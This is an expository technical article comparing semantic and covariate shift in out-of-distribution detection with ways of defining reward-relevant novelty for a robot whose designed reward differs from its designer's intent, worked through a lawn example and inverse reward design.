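# Semantic shift and covariate shift as a model for telling reward-relevant novelty from harmless novelty

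## Background: designed rewards, novel states and two kinds of shift

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (a program or a robot) chooses its behaviour using a numerical signal called the reward. At each step, the agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and a reward function returns a number for that state. The agent aims to maximise the total of these numbers. Researchers usually model this as a Markov decision process, which *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) defines with five items: a set of states S; a set of actions A; a transition rule T(s′ | s, a), the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s; a reward function r, which maps states to real numbers; and a horizon H, the number of steps over which the agent plans. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the optimal policy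 has the highest expected sum of rewards.

Designers usually build a reward from features instead of assigning a number to every state. They choose features, such as how much grass a path crosses or whether it reaches the goal, and give each one a weight. The reward of a path ξ is the weighted sum r(ξ; w) = wᵀφ(ξ), where φ(ξ) lists the path's feature totals and w lists the weights. This formula assigns a reward to any state that has features, including states the designer did not consider when choosing the weights.

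The formalism leaves open where r comes from. An Atari game supplies its own score. Ordering food or running a business, two of the tasks that Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, mention, comes with no score, and the objective is available only indirectly, through what the user intends. Someone has to turn that intention into a function. The *designed reward* is the function the agent actually receives. The *intended reward* is the one that would express what the designer wants, including whatever she never wrote down. (Many papers call these the proxy reward and the true reward.)

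A designed reward can easily differ from what its designer intended. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) attribute this difficulty to the designer having to specify both what to do and what not to do while doing it, when the list of things not to do has no natural end. Standard research measures have the same weakness. Leike and colleagues list BLEU, a common score for machine translation, among the measures that are poor proxies for real performance and yield degenerate results when a system optimises them directly.

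Before relying on a reward, a careful designer runs the agent in the situations she can think of and adjusts the weights until the behaviour looks right. This removes only the errors that change behaviour in those situations, so the gap between designed and intended reward shows mainly in states she did not foresee. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) gives the example of a self-driving car whose designer worked in clear weather and may have failed to specify that the car should slow down on a wet road, an omission that no dry-weather test would have exposed.

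Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a more drastic case. An engineer wants a robot to reach a target and expects it to encounter mostly grass and dirt. She trains a perception system to recognise these terrains and defines the reward on its output. The robot then encounters lava, which was not in the perception system's training data. The system returns a meaningless terrain label, the reward function turns that label into a number as it would any other, and the robot may drive into the lava even though every component worked as built. Cases like this motivate their method, inverse reward design, which treats the designed reward as evidence about the intended one.

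A designed reward can also fail in familiar situations. In one textbook example, a vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dust ejects it and collects it again. The designer knew about the dust, the floor and the machine. Even failures like this may involve novelty. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model them, they give the robot two sensors that both identify the terrain correctly in training. After deployment, some cells look like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other, so the robot gets a new combination of familiar readings.

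### Detectors and how researchers measure them

If unforeseen states cause the trouble, an obvious precaution is to detect when the agent has entered one. Researchers have worked on the corresponding problem for image classifiers for years. An input is in-distribution (ID) if it belongs to what the classifier was trained for, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. An OOD detector consists of a score and a threshold. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a large benchmark of detection methods, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) write S(x; f) for the score of image x under classifier f. The detector flags x when S(x; f) is at or above the threshold λ and accepts it otherwise.

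The simplest score in common use is the maximum softmax probability, the largest of the probabilities a classifier assigns to the classes it knows. A low maximum counts as a sign of novelty. Other scores measure how far the image's internal features lie from those of the training images. The central criticism in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) is that the first kind of method conflates high uncertainty with being OOD, the second conflates a large feature distance with being OOD, and more data or bigger models do not remove the resulting errors. For example, a classifier can be uncertain about a dog half hidden behind a sofa even though the image contains nothing new.

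Researchers usually report a detector's quality as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen ID input. Suppose three ID images score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and two OOD images score 0.3 and 0.6. The OOD image has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 83%. Guessing gives 50%. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it is convenient for comparing methods but less informative about how a detector will perform once someone has fixed the threshold λ.

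The false positive rate at 95% true positive rate (FPR@95) fills that gap, but papers disagree on which inputs are "positive". Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive, which makes FPR@95 the share of familiar images that the detector wrongly flags when its threshold catches 95% of the novel ones. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, treat ID inputs as positive, which makes it the share of novel images that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of the familiar ones. They also reverse the score, so familiar images get high values.

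These numbers can be very different. Imagine a detector that gives 90% of novel images scores far above any familiar image, and gives the other 10% scores distributed exactly like those of familiar images. To catch 95% of the novel images, the threshold has to be at the median familiar score, so the detector flags half of all familiar images and its FPR@95 is 50%. With ID as positive, the threshold is near the top of the familiar scores and the detector misses about 9.5% of novel images, so its FPR@95 is about 9.5%. The AUROC is 95% either way, provided the direction of the score is reversed along with the labels. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, recommend that engineers write detector requirements as a false positive rate at a stated true positive rate. This is good advice as long as the requirement also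 names the positive class.

### A blurred dog and a fox

A detector of this kind ranks inputs by how unusual they are, but not every unusual input is a problem. Suppose a classifier was trained only on sharp photographs of dogs and cats. A blurred photograph of a dog and a sharp photograph of a fox would both be new to it. A good classifier should still label the blurred photograph "dog", but it has no correct label for the fox.

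OOD research has made this difference into a pair of terms. Let P_tr(x, y) be the joint distribution of images x and labels y in training, and P_te(x, y) the one at test time. In the version of Yang and colleagues:

- Covariate shift means that P_tr(x) ≠ P_te(x) while P_tr(y | x) = P_te(y | x). The images look different, and the rule that connects an image to its label has not changed.
- Semantic shift means that the training label set Y_tr and the test label set Y_te have no member in common, Y_tr ∩ Y_te = ∅, so that P_tr(y) = 0 for every label y in Y_te.

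The blurred dog is a case of covariate shift and the fox a case of semantic shift. Under covariate shift, the classifier should generalise, meaning that it should still answer correctly. Under semantic shift, the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) says that "the model should not make any prediction". Most benchmarks test only whether the model abstains under semantic shift, while "full-spectrum" benchmarks put foxes and blurred dogs in the same test.

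The two cases have to be separated by label, because distance from the training data would not distinguish them. Zhang and colleagues propose a formal definition in which a distribution is OOD when nearly all of its probability falls in regions where the training distribution has essentially none. If no training photograph was heavily blurred, then heavily blurred dogs fit this definition as well as foxes do. Zhang and colleagues still class the blurred dogs as in-distribution because a blurry dog is still a dog, a judgment that depends on a person knowing what the picture shows.

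The condition P_tr(y | x) = P_te(y | x) has the same dependence. For an image unlike anything in the training set, the training data contain no value of P_tr(y | x). Someone has to supply it by looking at the blurred picture and judging that "dog" would have been the right label during training too. People make this judgment so easily for dogs that they don't mention it.

Some of the standard examples are harder to classify. The causes of covariate shift in autonomous systems that Hodge and colleagues list include a camera that begins to produce blurred images, more fog than the designers allowed for, biased sampling, and a car built for American roads and shipped to Britain. They also list a software module that assumes Celsius where the rest of the system assumes Fahrenheit. But a reading of 30 is hot in Celsius and below freezing in Fahrenheit, so the correct label for the same input has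 changed, and by their own definition this is not covariate shift. The fault is dangerous because the input looks ordinary.

### Other meanings of the two words

The meanings of "semantic shift" and "covariate shift" vary from paper to paper. "Covariate shift" is the older term and comes from the statistical literature on dataset shift, whose vocabulary Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) set out to unify in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*. Statisticians there treat covariate shift mostly as an estimation problem. The training set has too many inputs of one sort and too few of another, so they weight each training example by p_te(x)/p_tr(x) to make the sample resemble the one expected at test time. This method assumes that every test input could also have appeared in training, however rarely. But OOD researchers also apply the term to inputs for which p_tr(x)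 is practically zero, such as a pencil sketch given to a classifier trained on photographs.

The definition of "semantic shift" varies more. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, define it as a change in P(y | x) and merge it with what others call concept shift, although their illustrations are new classes, such as a fox that resembles a dog. Their definition includes cases where the correct labels change but the inputs don't. The disjoint-label definition excludes these cases because redefining an old label adds no new class. Hodge and colleagues count both the arrival of a new class (which they call label shift) and a changed definition of an existing one as semantic shift. Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, write semantic shift as P_te(y) ≠ P_tr(y).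 Taken literally, this also holds for a test set with the same classes in new proportions, but their discussion makes clear that they mean unseen classes. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls changes in proportion label shift and reserves "semantic" for novel classes.

The definition that differs most from the others uses no labels. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues, 2024) filters each image to keep its coarse structure, x_L, and treats the remainder as fine detail, x_H. Semantic shift is then a change in P(x_L), the distribution of coarse structure, while P(x_H | x_L), the distribution of detail given that structure, stays about the same. Covariate shift is a change in P(x_H | x_L) while P(x_L) stays the same. The definition correctly classes the blurred dog as covariate shift, because blur removes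 fine detail. It does not class a dog photographed at night as covariate shift, because darkness changes the coarse structure of the image, even though Viviers and colleagues give changed lighting as an example of a minor covariate shift. A program can apply the definition without a human labeller, but the definition tracks meaning only where meaning coincides with coarse structure.

Under the label-set definition, whether a shift is semantic or covariate depends on which labels are in the set. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) treats an image as produced by semantic features s and covariate features c, where only s affects the label, and it measures the degree of both kinds of shift. It also notes that beach and snow are background in many datasets but classes in ImageNet-21K, a very large collection of labelled images. Yang and colleagues describe a classifier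 whose only labels are "dog" and "vehicle". It may in effect have learned to tell animals from vehicles, which makes it unclear whether a cat is a new class or an unfamiliar sort of animal.

Some researchers want to detect covariate shift, not just tolerate it. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) places the two shifts on separate axes and describes a use for detecting each. One detector could flag that a bicycle belongs to an unknown category, and another could flag that night has fallen, when the categories are familiar but performance is likely to drop. Gabetni and colleagues accept that a model's predictions should be invariant to covariate shift, but they build a detector for it because gradual changes in medical, financial or sensor data can be a sign that predictions are about to become unreliable. In reinforcement learning, where there are no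 labels, "semantic" has also been used in another sense, to mean a change in how the environment behaves.

The label-set version is the most useful of these for a comparison with rewards because it specifies what must stay the same for the system to keep operating. We can then ask what would play that role for an agent.

### Near and far, new classes and failures

New classes also differ in how hard they are to spot. Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the training data, while far-OOD inputs hardly resemble it at all. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane and bird, Zhang and colleagues count photographs of other objects, such as bottles and apples, as near-OOD, and handwritten digits, textures and scenery as far-OOD. ImageNet-1K has a thousand very diverse classes, and similarity of meaning doesn't group the test sets clearly, so they sort them by how well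 existing detectors perform on them. Detectors' worse performance on near-OOD inputs in that setting is therefore partly a result of how the groups were chosen. Gabetni and colleagues extend "near" and "far" to covariate shift and say that the words mainly reflect difficulty.

Researchers also disagree about what a detector should flag. In new-class detection, it should flag every input from a class outside the training list, however the classifier labels it, whereas in failure detection it should flag every input the classifier gets wrong, whatever its class. Yang and colleagues point out that the first goal depends only on where the data come from, while the second depends on the particular model, so the same image can be out-of-distribution for one classifier and in-distribution for another.

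Both failure detection and new-class detection should flag the fox, because a classifier with no label for foxes cannot classify one correctly. The two goals differ on known classes. If the classifier mistakes the blurred dog for a cat, failure detection should flag the image, but new-class detection should not. The same is true of a sharp photograph of a dog that the classifier gets wrong. Safety is the usual motive for failure detection and was often the stated motive for new-class detection too, but even a perfect new-class detector would not flag any misclassified dog.

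### Two routes to a target

The robot on the lawn has a similar problem. In a small version of it, the robot earns +1 for reaching a target, 0 for each unit of dirt it crosses and −0.2 for each unit of grass. The shorter of its two routes runs entirely over dirt and is worth 1.0. The longer one crosses 1.5 units of grass and is worth 1 − 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.7. The robot therefore takes the short route, which is worth 0.3 more. The layout is modelled on the gridworld of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, where in one set of experiments the rewards were +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. Setting dirt to zero simplifies the arithmetic.

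The short route might also cross a strip of ground that appeared on none of the maps the designer tried. If the terrain classifier labels the strip "dirt", the designed reward still values the route at 1.0, and nothing in the calculation shows that the ground is new. The strip might be dirt darkened by rain, paving, a flower bed or lava. The robot needs to distinguish *reward-relevant novelty*, which should stop it from relying on the designed reward, from *harmless novelty*, under which it can still do so.

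An image classifier's answer would depend on whether the terrain is a known type. Dark, wet dirt is still dirt, so the robot may continue. Paving, flower beds and lava are all new classes, so the robot should stop for each of them, though the lawn's owner would probably not mind it being on the paving.

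## Definitions: what could take the place of the class label

Whether the paving is a new class depends on how someone defined the terrain classes. If the classes are "dirt" and "grass", paving is a new class. If they are "fine to drive on" and "better avoided", paving belongs to an existing class, even though no training picture showed any.

Yang and colleagues face the same difficulty with the cat, which is new to a classifier of dogs and vehicles but not to one that has in effect learned "animal" and "vehicle". They call this case a "semantically-grounded covariate shift" and keep such classes out of ImageNet-OOD, their test set of new classes. They use WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree from general to specific, to find the broadest categories that would still keep the training classes apart, and they drop candidate classes that fall under these categories. A deployed system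 may still encounter the kinds of classes that the test set leaves out.

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, express the dependence on the label set geometrically. They treat each of the k training classes as a round cloud of points with its centre at μᵢ. The Semantic Difference Space is the span of the differences between the centres,

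S = span({μ₁ − μ₂, …, μₖ₋₁ − μₖ}),

and the Covariate Space C contains every direction perpendicular to S. Suppose dogs have their centre at (0, 0), vehicles at (1, 0) and cats at (0, 1), so that the horizontal coordinate separates animals from machines and the vertical one records ears and muzzles. With "dog" and "vehicle" as the only classes, S is the horizontal axis. Cats differ from dogs only vertically, which puts the whole difference in C. Long and colleagues prove that a linear classifier, under mild assumptions about its training, ends up with no weight on C. Its outputs for cats then have the same distribution as its outputs for dogs, and no detector that works from those outputs can separate them. Adding "cat" to the label set makes S the whole plane, and the same difference becomes semantic.

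A set of k classes spans at most k − 1 dimensions, so a classifier trained on few labels is insensitive to most of the ways things can differ. Long and colleagues apply this to dog breeds. They accept an unseen breed as a fair test of a detector trained on ImageNet-1K, because many of the dataset's thousand classes are breeds. They consider the same test inappropriate for CIFAR-10, which has no such fine-grained labels.

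For the general, non-linear case, they replace the centres with a function g that maps an image's features to the correct class scores. A feature sᵢ belongs to the Semantic Difference Space if ∂g/∂sᵢ is not zero everywhere, and the remaining features are covariates. They then bound how strongly a trained classifier f can still respond to a covariate c. Over a region where c runs from a to b, the bound on |∂f/∂c| is proportional to the training loss divided by (b − a)², so the response vanishes as the loss goes to zero. But if a covariate hardly varied in training, a and b are close together and the bound is very loose. If the photographer only went out in clear weather, the theorem doesn't rule out a strong response to fog. This may partly explain why the detectors that Yang and colleagues tested responded so strongly to changes of style.

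### Three candidates for a reward

A reward function has no label set. The lawn robot's designer listed some terrains, but only as inputs, and she cares whether the resulting reward value is correct. Under covariate shift, the correct label for each input stays the same, so the classifier may keep labeling inputs. A similar condition for rewards has to refer to the intended reward, because only that determines which reward value is correct.

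*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* allows for this with an alternative definition, in which a detector should find samples to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". Here, "want" refers to the preference of whoever deploys the model, and for a reward, the intended reward expresses that preference. Let R be the designed reward and R* the intended one. R* can enter a definition of reward-relevant novelty in at least three ways.

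One is to take over Long and colleagues' definition with R* in place of g. Describe a state s by features z₁(s), …, zₙ(s), such as the type of terrain, its colour and its temperature. A feature is relevant if the intended reward changes with it somewhere. A novel state is then reward-relevant if a relevant feature takes a value outside Zᵢ, the set of values it had while the designer was at work:

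zᵢ(s) ∉ Zᵢ for some i with ∂R*/∂zᵢ ≢ 0.

One can't take a derivative with respect to terrain type, so for features like it the condition is that two states differing only in that feature can have different intended rewards. This *relevant-feature* definition corresponds to new-class detection, but it departs from the original in that R* has to cover all states, including those that nobody has considered. Long and colleagues define g on the training distribution only. The ground was never hot on the designer's test lawns, so temperature made no difference there, and a literal reading of their definition would make temperature a covariate and lava a harmless change of appearance.

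The *reward-error* definition asks instead whether the designed reward is wrong by more than some tolerance ε:

|R(p(s)) − R*(s)| > ε,

where p(s) is what the perception system reports about s, and the two rewards share a reference point. Ordinary dirt, worth 0 under both, will do for the lawn. This corresponds to failure detection, which Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, advocate for classifiers. They let the deployed model determine what counts as OOD, whatever kind of shift is responsible.

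Under the *decision-regret* definition, a novelty matters if it makes the robot choose worse than it could have. Let ξ_R be the path with the highest designed reward. The regret is

ρ = max_ξ R*(ξ) − R*(ξ_R),

and the novelty is reward-relevant if ρ > 0. Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, define regret in the same way, as the loss from the action taken minus the loss from the best action available, ℓ(w, a) − ℓ(w, a*), where w is the state of the world.

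Boult and colleagues treat the label a classifier reports as its action. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the regret on a known class is 1 exactly when the classifier is mistaken. Error and regret therefore coincide for classifiers, and failure detection corresponds to both. An agent, however, can make an error that causes no regret, such as being wrong about a place it never visits.

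A state must also be new for any of the three definitions to apply. The vacuum cleaner that ejects its dust and collects it again has high regret even though nothing is new, so regret alone can't show that the situation has changed. In the lawn example, the designed reward was right about everything the designer tried, so any error comes from what is new.

### Six novelties on one lawn

The short route has a designed reward of 1.0 and the long route 0.7. Suppose a strip of the short route is new, and the terrain classifier labels it "dirt", so its designed reward is 0. The strip might be repainted dirt (intended reward 0), mud (−0.1) or lava (−10).

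Other novelties don't change the dirt on the short route. Lava may lie in a corner that neither route crosses. Gold may lie on the long route, worth 5 to the owner and nothing under the designed reward, and the robot could collect it by taking a detour that reduces the reward by 0.3. Fog may make the classifier label two ordinary grass cells on the short route, worth −0.2 each, as dirt. The table uses a tolerance of 0.05 for the reward error.

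| Novelty | Designed reward | Intended reward | Relevant feature has a new value | Reward error above 0.05 | Decision regret above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repainted dirt on the short route | 0 | 0 | no | no (0) | no (0) |
| Mud on the short route | 0 | −0.1 | yes | yes (0.1) | no (0) |
| Lava on the short route | 0 | −10 | yes | yes (10) | yes (9.7) |
| Lava on neither route | 0 | −10 | yes | yes (10) | no (0) |
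| Gold on the long route | 0 | 5 | yes | yes (5) | yes (4.7) |
| Fog over two grass cells on the short route | 0 per cell | −0.2 per cell | no | yes (0.2 per cell) | yes (0.1) |

The robot takes the short route because it appears to be worth 1.0, which is 0.3 more than the long route. An error about these values causes regret only if it changes which route is better. Mud reduces the short route to 0.9, which is still the better choice, so the regret is zero. With lava, the short route is worth −9 and the long route 0.7, so the regret is 9.7. With gold, the long route is worth 5.7 and the robot gets only 1.0, so the regret is 4.7. In the fog, the short route is worth 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The error of 0.4 is just large enough to make the long route better, and the regret is 0.1.

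The definitions agree on repainted dirt, lava on the short route and gold. They disagree on mud and the distant lava, where the designed reward is wrong but the error has no consequence. No tolerance would make the error column match the regret column, because flagging the fog requires a tolerance below 0.2, and any such tolerance also flags the distant lava, whose error is 10.

The fog case is the more serious disagreement. Both terrains in the scene are familiar, and the correct label for each cell is the same as in clear weather. Only the appearance has changed, so this is an ordinary covariate shift, but the classifier gets the two grass cells wrong. A full-spectrum benchmark would penalise a detector for flagging the scene, even though the reward is misleading there.

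The comparison should include the perception step, because the robot acts on the reward it computes from what it perceives, and the question is whether it should rely on that reward. Comparing R(s) with R*(s) directly would give an error of zero for the grass, since the designed reward would have been right if it had received the label "grass". That comparison is more useful to an engineer deciding which component to repair, because it locates the fault in perception. But perception also gave the lava a wrong terrain label, and that does not make the lava harmless.

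Gold raises a different doubt. All three definitions treat it as they treat lava, though a robot that ignores the gold does nothing worse than miss an opportunity. Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, use a one-sided criterion. They write C_E(π) for the cost, between 0 and 1, that a policy π incurs in an environment E. A new distribution D′ of environments counts as OOD only if the expected cost is higher than under the training distribution D:

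E_{E′∼D′}[C_{E′}(π)] > E_{E∼D}[C_E(π)].

Their example is a drone whose policy is insensitive to colour and lighting. Its detector should ignore changes in lighting but raise an alarm when there are more obstacles.

If the cost measures the shortfall in intended reward, gold does not count as OOD on the lawn, because the robot's usual run goes as well as before. Mud does count, because the run is 0.1 worse, even though going around the mud would have been even worse. Farid and colleagues' criterion compares a policy's performance with its own earlier performance, while regret compares it with that of the best alternative. Their criterion is suitable if a designer wants to know when a robot's performance has dropped, but regret is the better measure if she wants to know whether a corrected reward would change what the robot does.

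### World, observation and agent novelty

Boult and colleagues built their framework to cover many kinds of system, from image recognition to reinforcement learning. It separates where something is new from how much harm the novelty does, which the lawn example treated as one question. They distinguish the state of the world, w, from the observation x = P(w), where the perceptual operator P covers the sensors and any processing outside the agent. The agent turns observations into internal states and actions. An experience record E contains every world state the agent has been through, whether or not the agent remembers it.

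Their three basic types of novelty are these:

- A world state w′ is a *world novelty* if it is sufficiently unlike everything in the record, min_{w∈E} D_w(w, w′) > δ_w. D_w is a measure of dissimilarity chosen for the task, and δ_w is a threshold.
- It is an *observation novelty* if the same holds for what the agent's sensors deliver, with a dissimilarity D_o and a threshold δ_o.
- It is an *agent novelty* if the agent cannot match the observation to any of its internal states, or assigns it to a state reserved for novel inputs.

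The types of novelty can occur separately. If the terrain classifier is part of P, lava labelled "dirt" is a world novelty that produces an ordinary observation. Boult and colleagues call this *imperceptible* novelty, and also *ignored* novelty, because the agent does not register it. If P ends at the camera, the glowing pixels are an observation novelty, and the failure is in the agent's own processing. Fog is not a world novelty if D_w compares only terrain, because the foggy lawn is then the same as a clear one. The strange image still costs the robot 0.1, but it is a *faux* novelty, their term for novelty in the observation or the agent with none in the world.

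Choosing D therefore involves some judgment about relevance. Two different things may have zero dissimilarity if they are equivalent for the task, so a designer can keep repainted dirt from counting as novel by leaving out colour. *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty* (2025), which merges the world, observation and agent spaces into one, also permits a dissimilarity measure that ignores changes irrelevant to the task. But Boult and colleagues warn against deciding in advance what matters, since a novel state may affect the task in unpredictable ways. For example, if a designer left temperature out of D_w because it had never mattered on a lawn, D_w would not register the heat that indicates lava.

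Boult and colleagues treat regret separately from novelty and assess it after the event. They define it for the world, for the observations and for the agent, and combine it with the types of novelty. *Managed* novelty is world novelty that leads to little regret. Repainted dirt, mud and distant lava are all examples, whether or not the robot notices them. Their own example is a simulated pole-balancing agent that performs just as well under altered gravity. *Handwriting Recognition with Novelty* (Prijatelj, Grieggs and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a document in a new language with a familiar alphabet, which a system that transcribes single characters can handle as before.

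The formula for managed novelty includes only the agent's regret, which depends on the perceptual operator. A robot that mistakes lava for dirt has no regret by this measure, so the formula alone might count the lava as managed. Boult and colleagues' table of all the combinations is stricter, because it requires a managed novelty to have both little world regret and little observation regret.

Boult and colleagues define *nuisance* novelty as novelty for which world regret and observation regret differ significantly, in either direction. The name is misleading because it suggests that the novelty is harmless. The lava on the lawn is a nuisance novelty because its world regret is 9.7 and its observation regret is 0. The observation regret is 0 because the best possible agent would also take the short route if all it had was a row of cells marked "dirt".

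A later paper, *Human Activity Recognition in an Open World* (Prijatelj, Grieggs and colleagues, 2022), blurs this distinction by using the term for task-irrelevant novelty while also citing the definition by disagreement. In one of its examples, someone is dancing in a shirt of a colour the system has never encountered, and the system reports a new activity. In another, someone has knocked over a camera, so the picture is rotated but the activities in it are still familiar. Both meanings apply to these cases, because the novelty is irrelevant to the task and the two regrets disagree. Only the definition by disagreement applies to the lava example.

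The connection with rewards is closer in the handwriting work, where Prijatelj and colleagues derive world regret from the error against ground-truth labels and observation regret from what counts as important in the agent's own model, such as a neural network's loss function. For the lawn robot, the agent's own measure is the designed reward and the ground truth is the intended reward. The robot always takes the path that the designed reward ranks highest, so its regret by that measure is zero, and any disagreement between the two regrets equals the decision regret ρ. On this reading, nuisance novelty is nearly the same as reward-relevant novelty. Their example of nuisance novelty, a stain that a system keeps reading as a character, also resembles the fog in that the text on the page is familiar but the transcription is wrong.

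The framework provides a way to state which of these definitions someone is using, but it does not determine which one to use. Boult and colleagues note that every choice of dissimilarities, thresholds and regret functions gives a different theory of novelty, and that any task has infinitely many such theories.

### Choosing between the definitions

The relevant-feature definition is attractive mainly because it depends on neither the map nor the policy. An engineer could decide once that terrain matters and colour doesn't, then build a detector that works on every lawn and for every robot. However, the definition is over-inclusive. Paving and repainted dirt both have a designed reward of 0 and an intended reward of 0, yet paving counts as reward-relevant because it is a new value of "terrain type", while repainted dirt does not. They are classified differently because the designer recorded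 colour separately from terrain. With a single feature called "surface", the robot would have to stop for both.

The condition that ∂R*/∂zᵢ is nonzero somewhere is also very easy to meet. For example, colour becomes relevant when the paint is wet and the robot could carry it onto the patio. A classifier's short label set makes most features irrelevant, but a designer's intentions have no such limit. Krakovna and colleagues observed about side effects that the list of things a designer would not want has no natural end. If nearly every feature affects the intended reward in some situation, the definition flags almost everything new while still missing the fog.

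Reward error is also independent of the map and the policy, and it has degrees. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* compares the question of when an image becomes OOD with the old puzzle of how many grains one can remove from a heap of sand before it stops being a heap. Going by labels, "African bush elephant" may count as a new class for a system that knows "African elephant". Its remedy is to measure the amount of shift instead of settling membership. Rewards already have a unit for this, and the tolerance can follow from what the designer is prepared to lose. If the error of every path is at most ε, and ξ* is the path she would really want, then

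R*(ξ*) − R*(ξ_R) ≤ [R(ξ*) + ε] − [R(ξ_R) − ε] ≤ 2ε,

because R(ξ*) cannot exceed R(ξ_R). With an error of at most ε per state and a horizon of H steps, the regret is at most 2Hε. A designer who would accept a loss of 0.1 over 50 steps therefore needs a per-state tolerance of 0.001, which is safe but would stop the robot for a great many things that don't matter.

The errors are meaningful, however, only once someone has fixed a reference point. Over a fixed horizon of H steps, adding a constant c to the intended reward of every state adds cH to the total for every path, so the best path and the regrets stay the same. But the error at every state changes by c, and if c is large enough, the error at every familiar patch of dirt exceeds the tolerance. Doubling the intended reward has a similar effect on the errors without changing what the robot ought to do. Measuring reward relative to ordinary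 dirt removes the constant on this lawn, but the choice of reference point is less obvious when no state is clearly ordinary.

Constants are not a problem for decision regret, and it comes closest to what a designer worries about when the robot is about to move. Its weakness is that it depends on the map and the robot as well as on the novelty. If the long route crossed only a quarter of a unit of grass, it would be worth 0.95, and the same mud that was harmless would now produce a regret of 0.05. If it crossed three units, it would be worth 0.4, and the robot would be right to take the short route through the fog. Lava in the corner causes no regret now but may cause a great deal once someone moves the target. A robot that always takes the long route would have no regret from lava on the short one, though it would know no more about lava than any other robot. If a detector learns from regret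 which things are harmless, what it learns may not hold for another map or robot.

Regret therefore seems the right measure for deciding the next move. Reward error would be better for a record that the robot will keep and reuse on other lawns, despite the reference point. The relevant-feature definition most resembles semantic shift, but it is the weakest choice here, except perhaps as a quick filter before the other two.

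All three definitions contain R*, which the robot cannot observe. In an experiment, researchers can write down an intended reward, hide it from the agent and use it to score the detector. Boult and colleagues state that only an oracle with access to the ground truth can compute regret in the world. An agent can only approximate its regret, even if it knows the right action, because the best decision on limited data can still turn out badly. A deployed image detector also lacks the correct label of a new picture, but it has the complete label set, which someone wrote down before training began, whereas nobody has written down R* for lava.

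Farid and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the robot can measure its true cost at the end of each run. They consider this assumption fairly benign in robotics, and it is for their examples. A drone with a depth sensor can record how close it came to an obstacle, and a robot arm with a camera can check whether it lifted the object. They use the training environments to compute an upper bound on the policy's expected cost that holds with high probability. If the costs in new environments exceed the bound by more than chance would explain, the detector reports that the robot is operating out of distribution. It can also report that the environments are within distribution, or that the evidence is inconclusive.

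On the lawn, the only measurement available is the designed reward, which gives 1.0 to a run across lava. A detector that used this reward as the cost would not flag the run. Even with an accurate cost, the detector would need data from a completed run, and the robot can complete at most one run across lava. Before it starts, the robot has only the designed reward and whatever it can infer from someone having chosen those weights for lawns of dirt and grass.

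## What a designed reward reveals about features it never met

Inverse reward design is a way of making that inference. It assumes that a designer chooses weights for the behaviour they produce in the environments in front of her, so the weights are evidence about what she wants in those environments. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with how people understand "some of the apples are red". The sentence would be literally true if all the apples were red, but a listener concludes that some are not, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. Similarly, the robot should infer which intentions would have led someone to write this reward for this lawn.

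### From weights to a posterior

Let w̃ be the designed weights, w* the intended weights and M̃ the training environment, meaning its states, actions and transition rule without a reward. The designer also has a model of the robot, π(ξ | w̃, M̃), which is the probability that the robot takes path ξ when she gives it the weights w̃. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make this probability proportional to exp(w̃ᵀφ(ξ)), so the robot usually takes a good path but not always the best one. Let φ̃(w̃) be the average feature totals of the paths the robot would take in training with these weights. The likelihood of the designed weights is then

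P(w̃ | w*, M̃) = exp(β w*ᵀφ̃(w̃)) / Z(w*), with Z(w*) = ∫ exp(β w*ᵀφ̃(v)) dv.

The product w*ᵀφ̃(w̃) is the intended reward that the robot would collect in training by following the designed weights. The number β describes the designer's skill. At β = 0 she picks weights at random, and as β grows she almost always picks the best ones. The integral Z(w*) runs over all the weights v that she could have written instead. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability that the intended weights are w is

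P(w* = w | w̃, M̃) ∝ [exp(β wᵀφ̃(w̃)) / Z(w)] · P(w),

where the prior P(w) describes what the robot assumes about the intended weights before it receives a reward.

Suppose the designer has only two sets of weights to choose from. With the first, the robot goes around a patch of grass on the training lawn, and with the second it crosses 5 units of grass. Apart from any penalty for grass, both paths earn 1. If she values grass at −0.2 per unit, the first set earns an intended reward of 1 and the second earns 0. With β = 2, she picks the first set with probability e²/(e² + e⁰) ≈ 0.88. If she doesn't mind grass, both sets earn 1 and she is equally likely to pick either. A robot that started with even odds on whether she minds grass and received the first set should now put the probability that she does at 0.88/(0.88 + 0.5) ≈ 64%.

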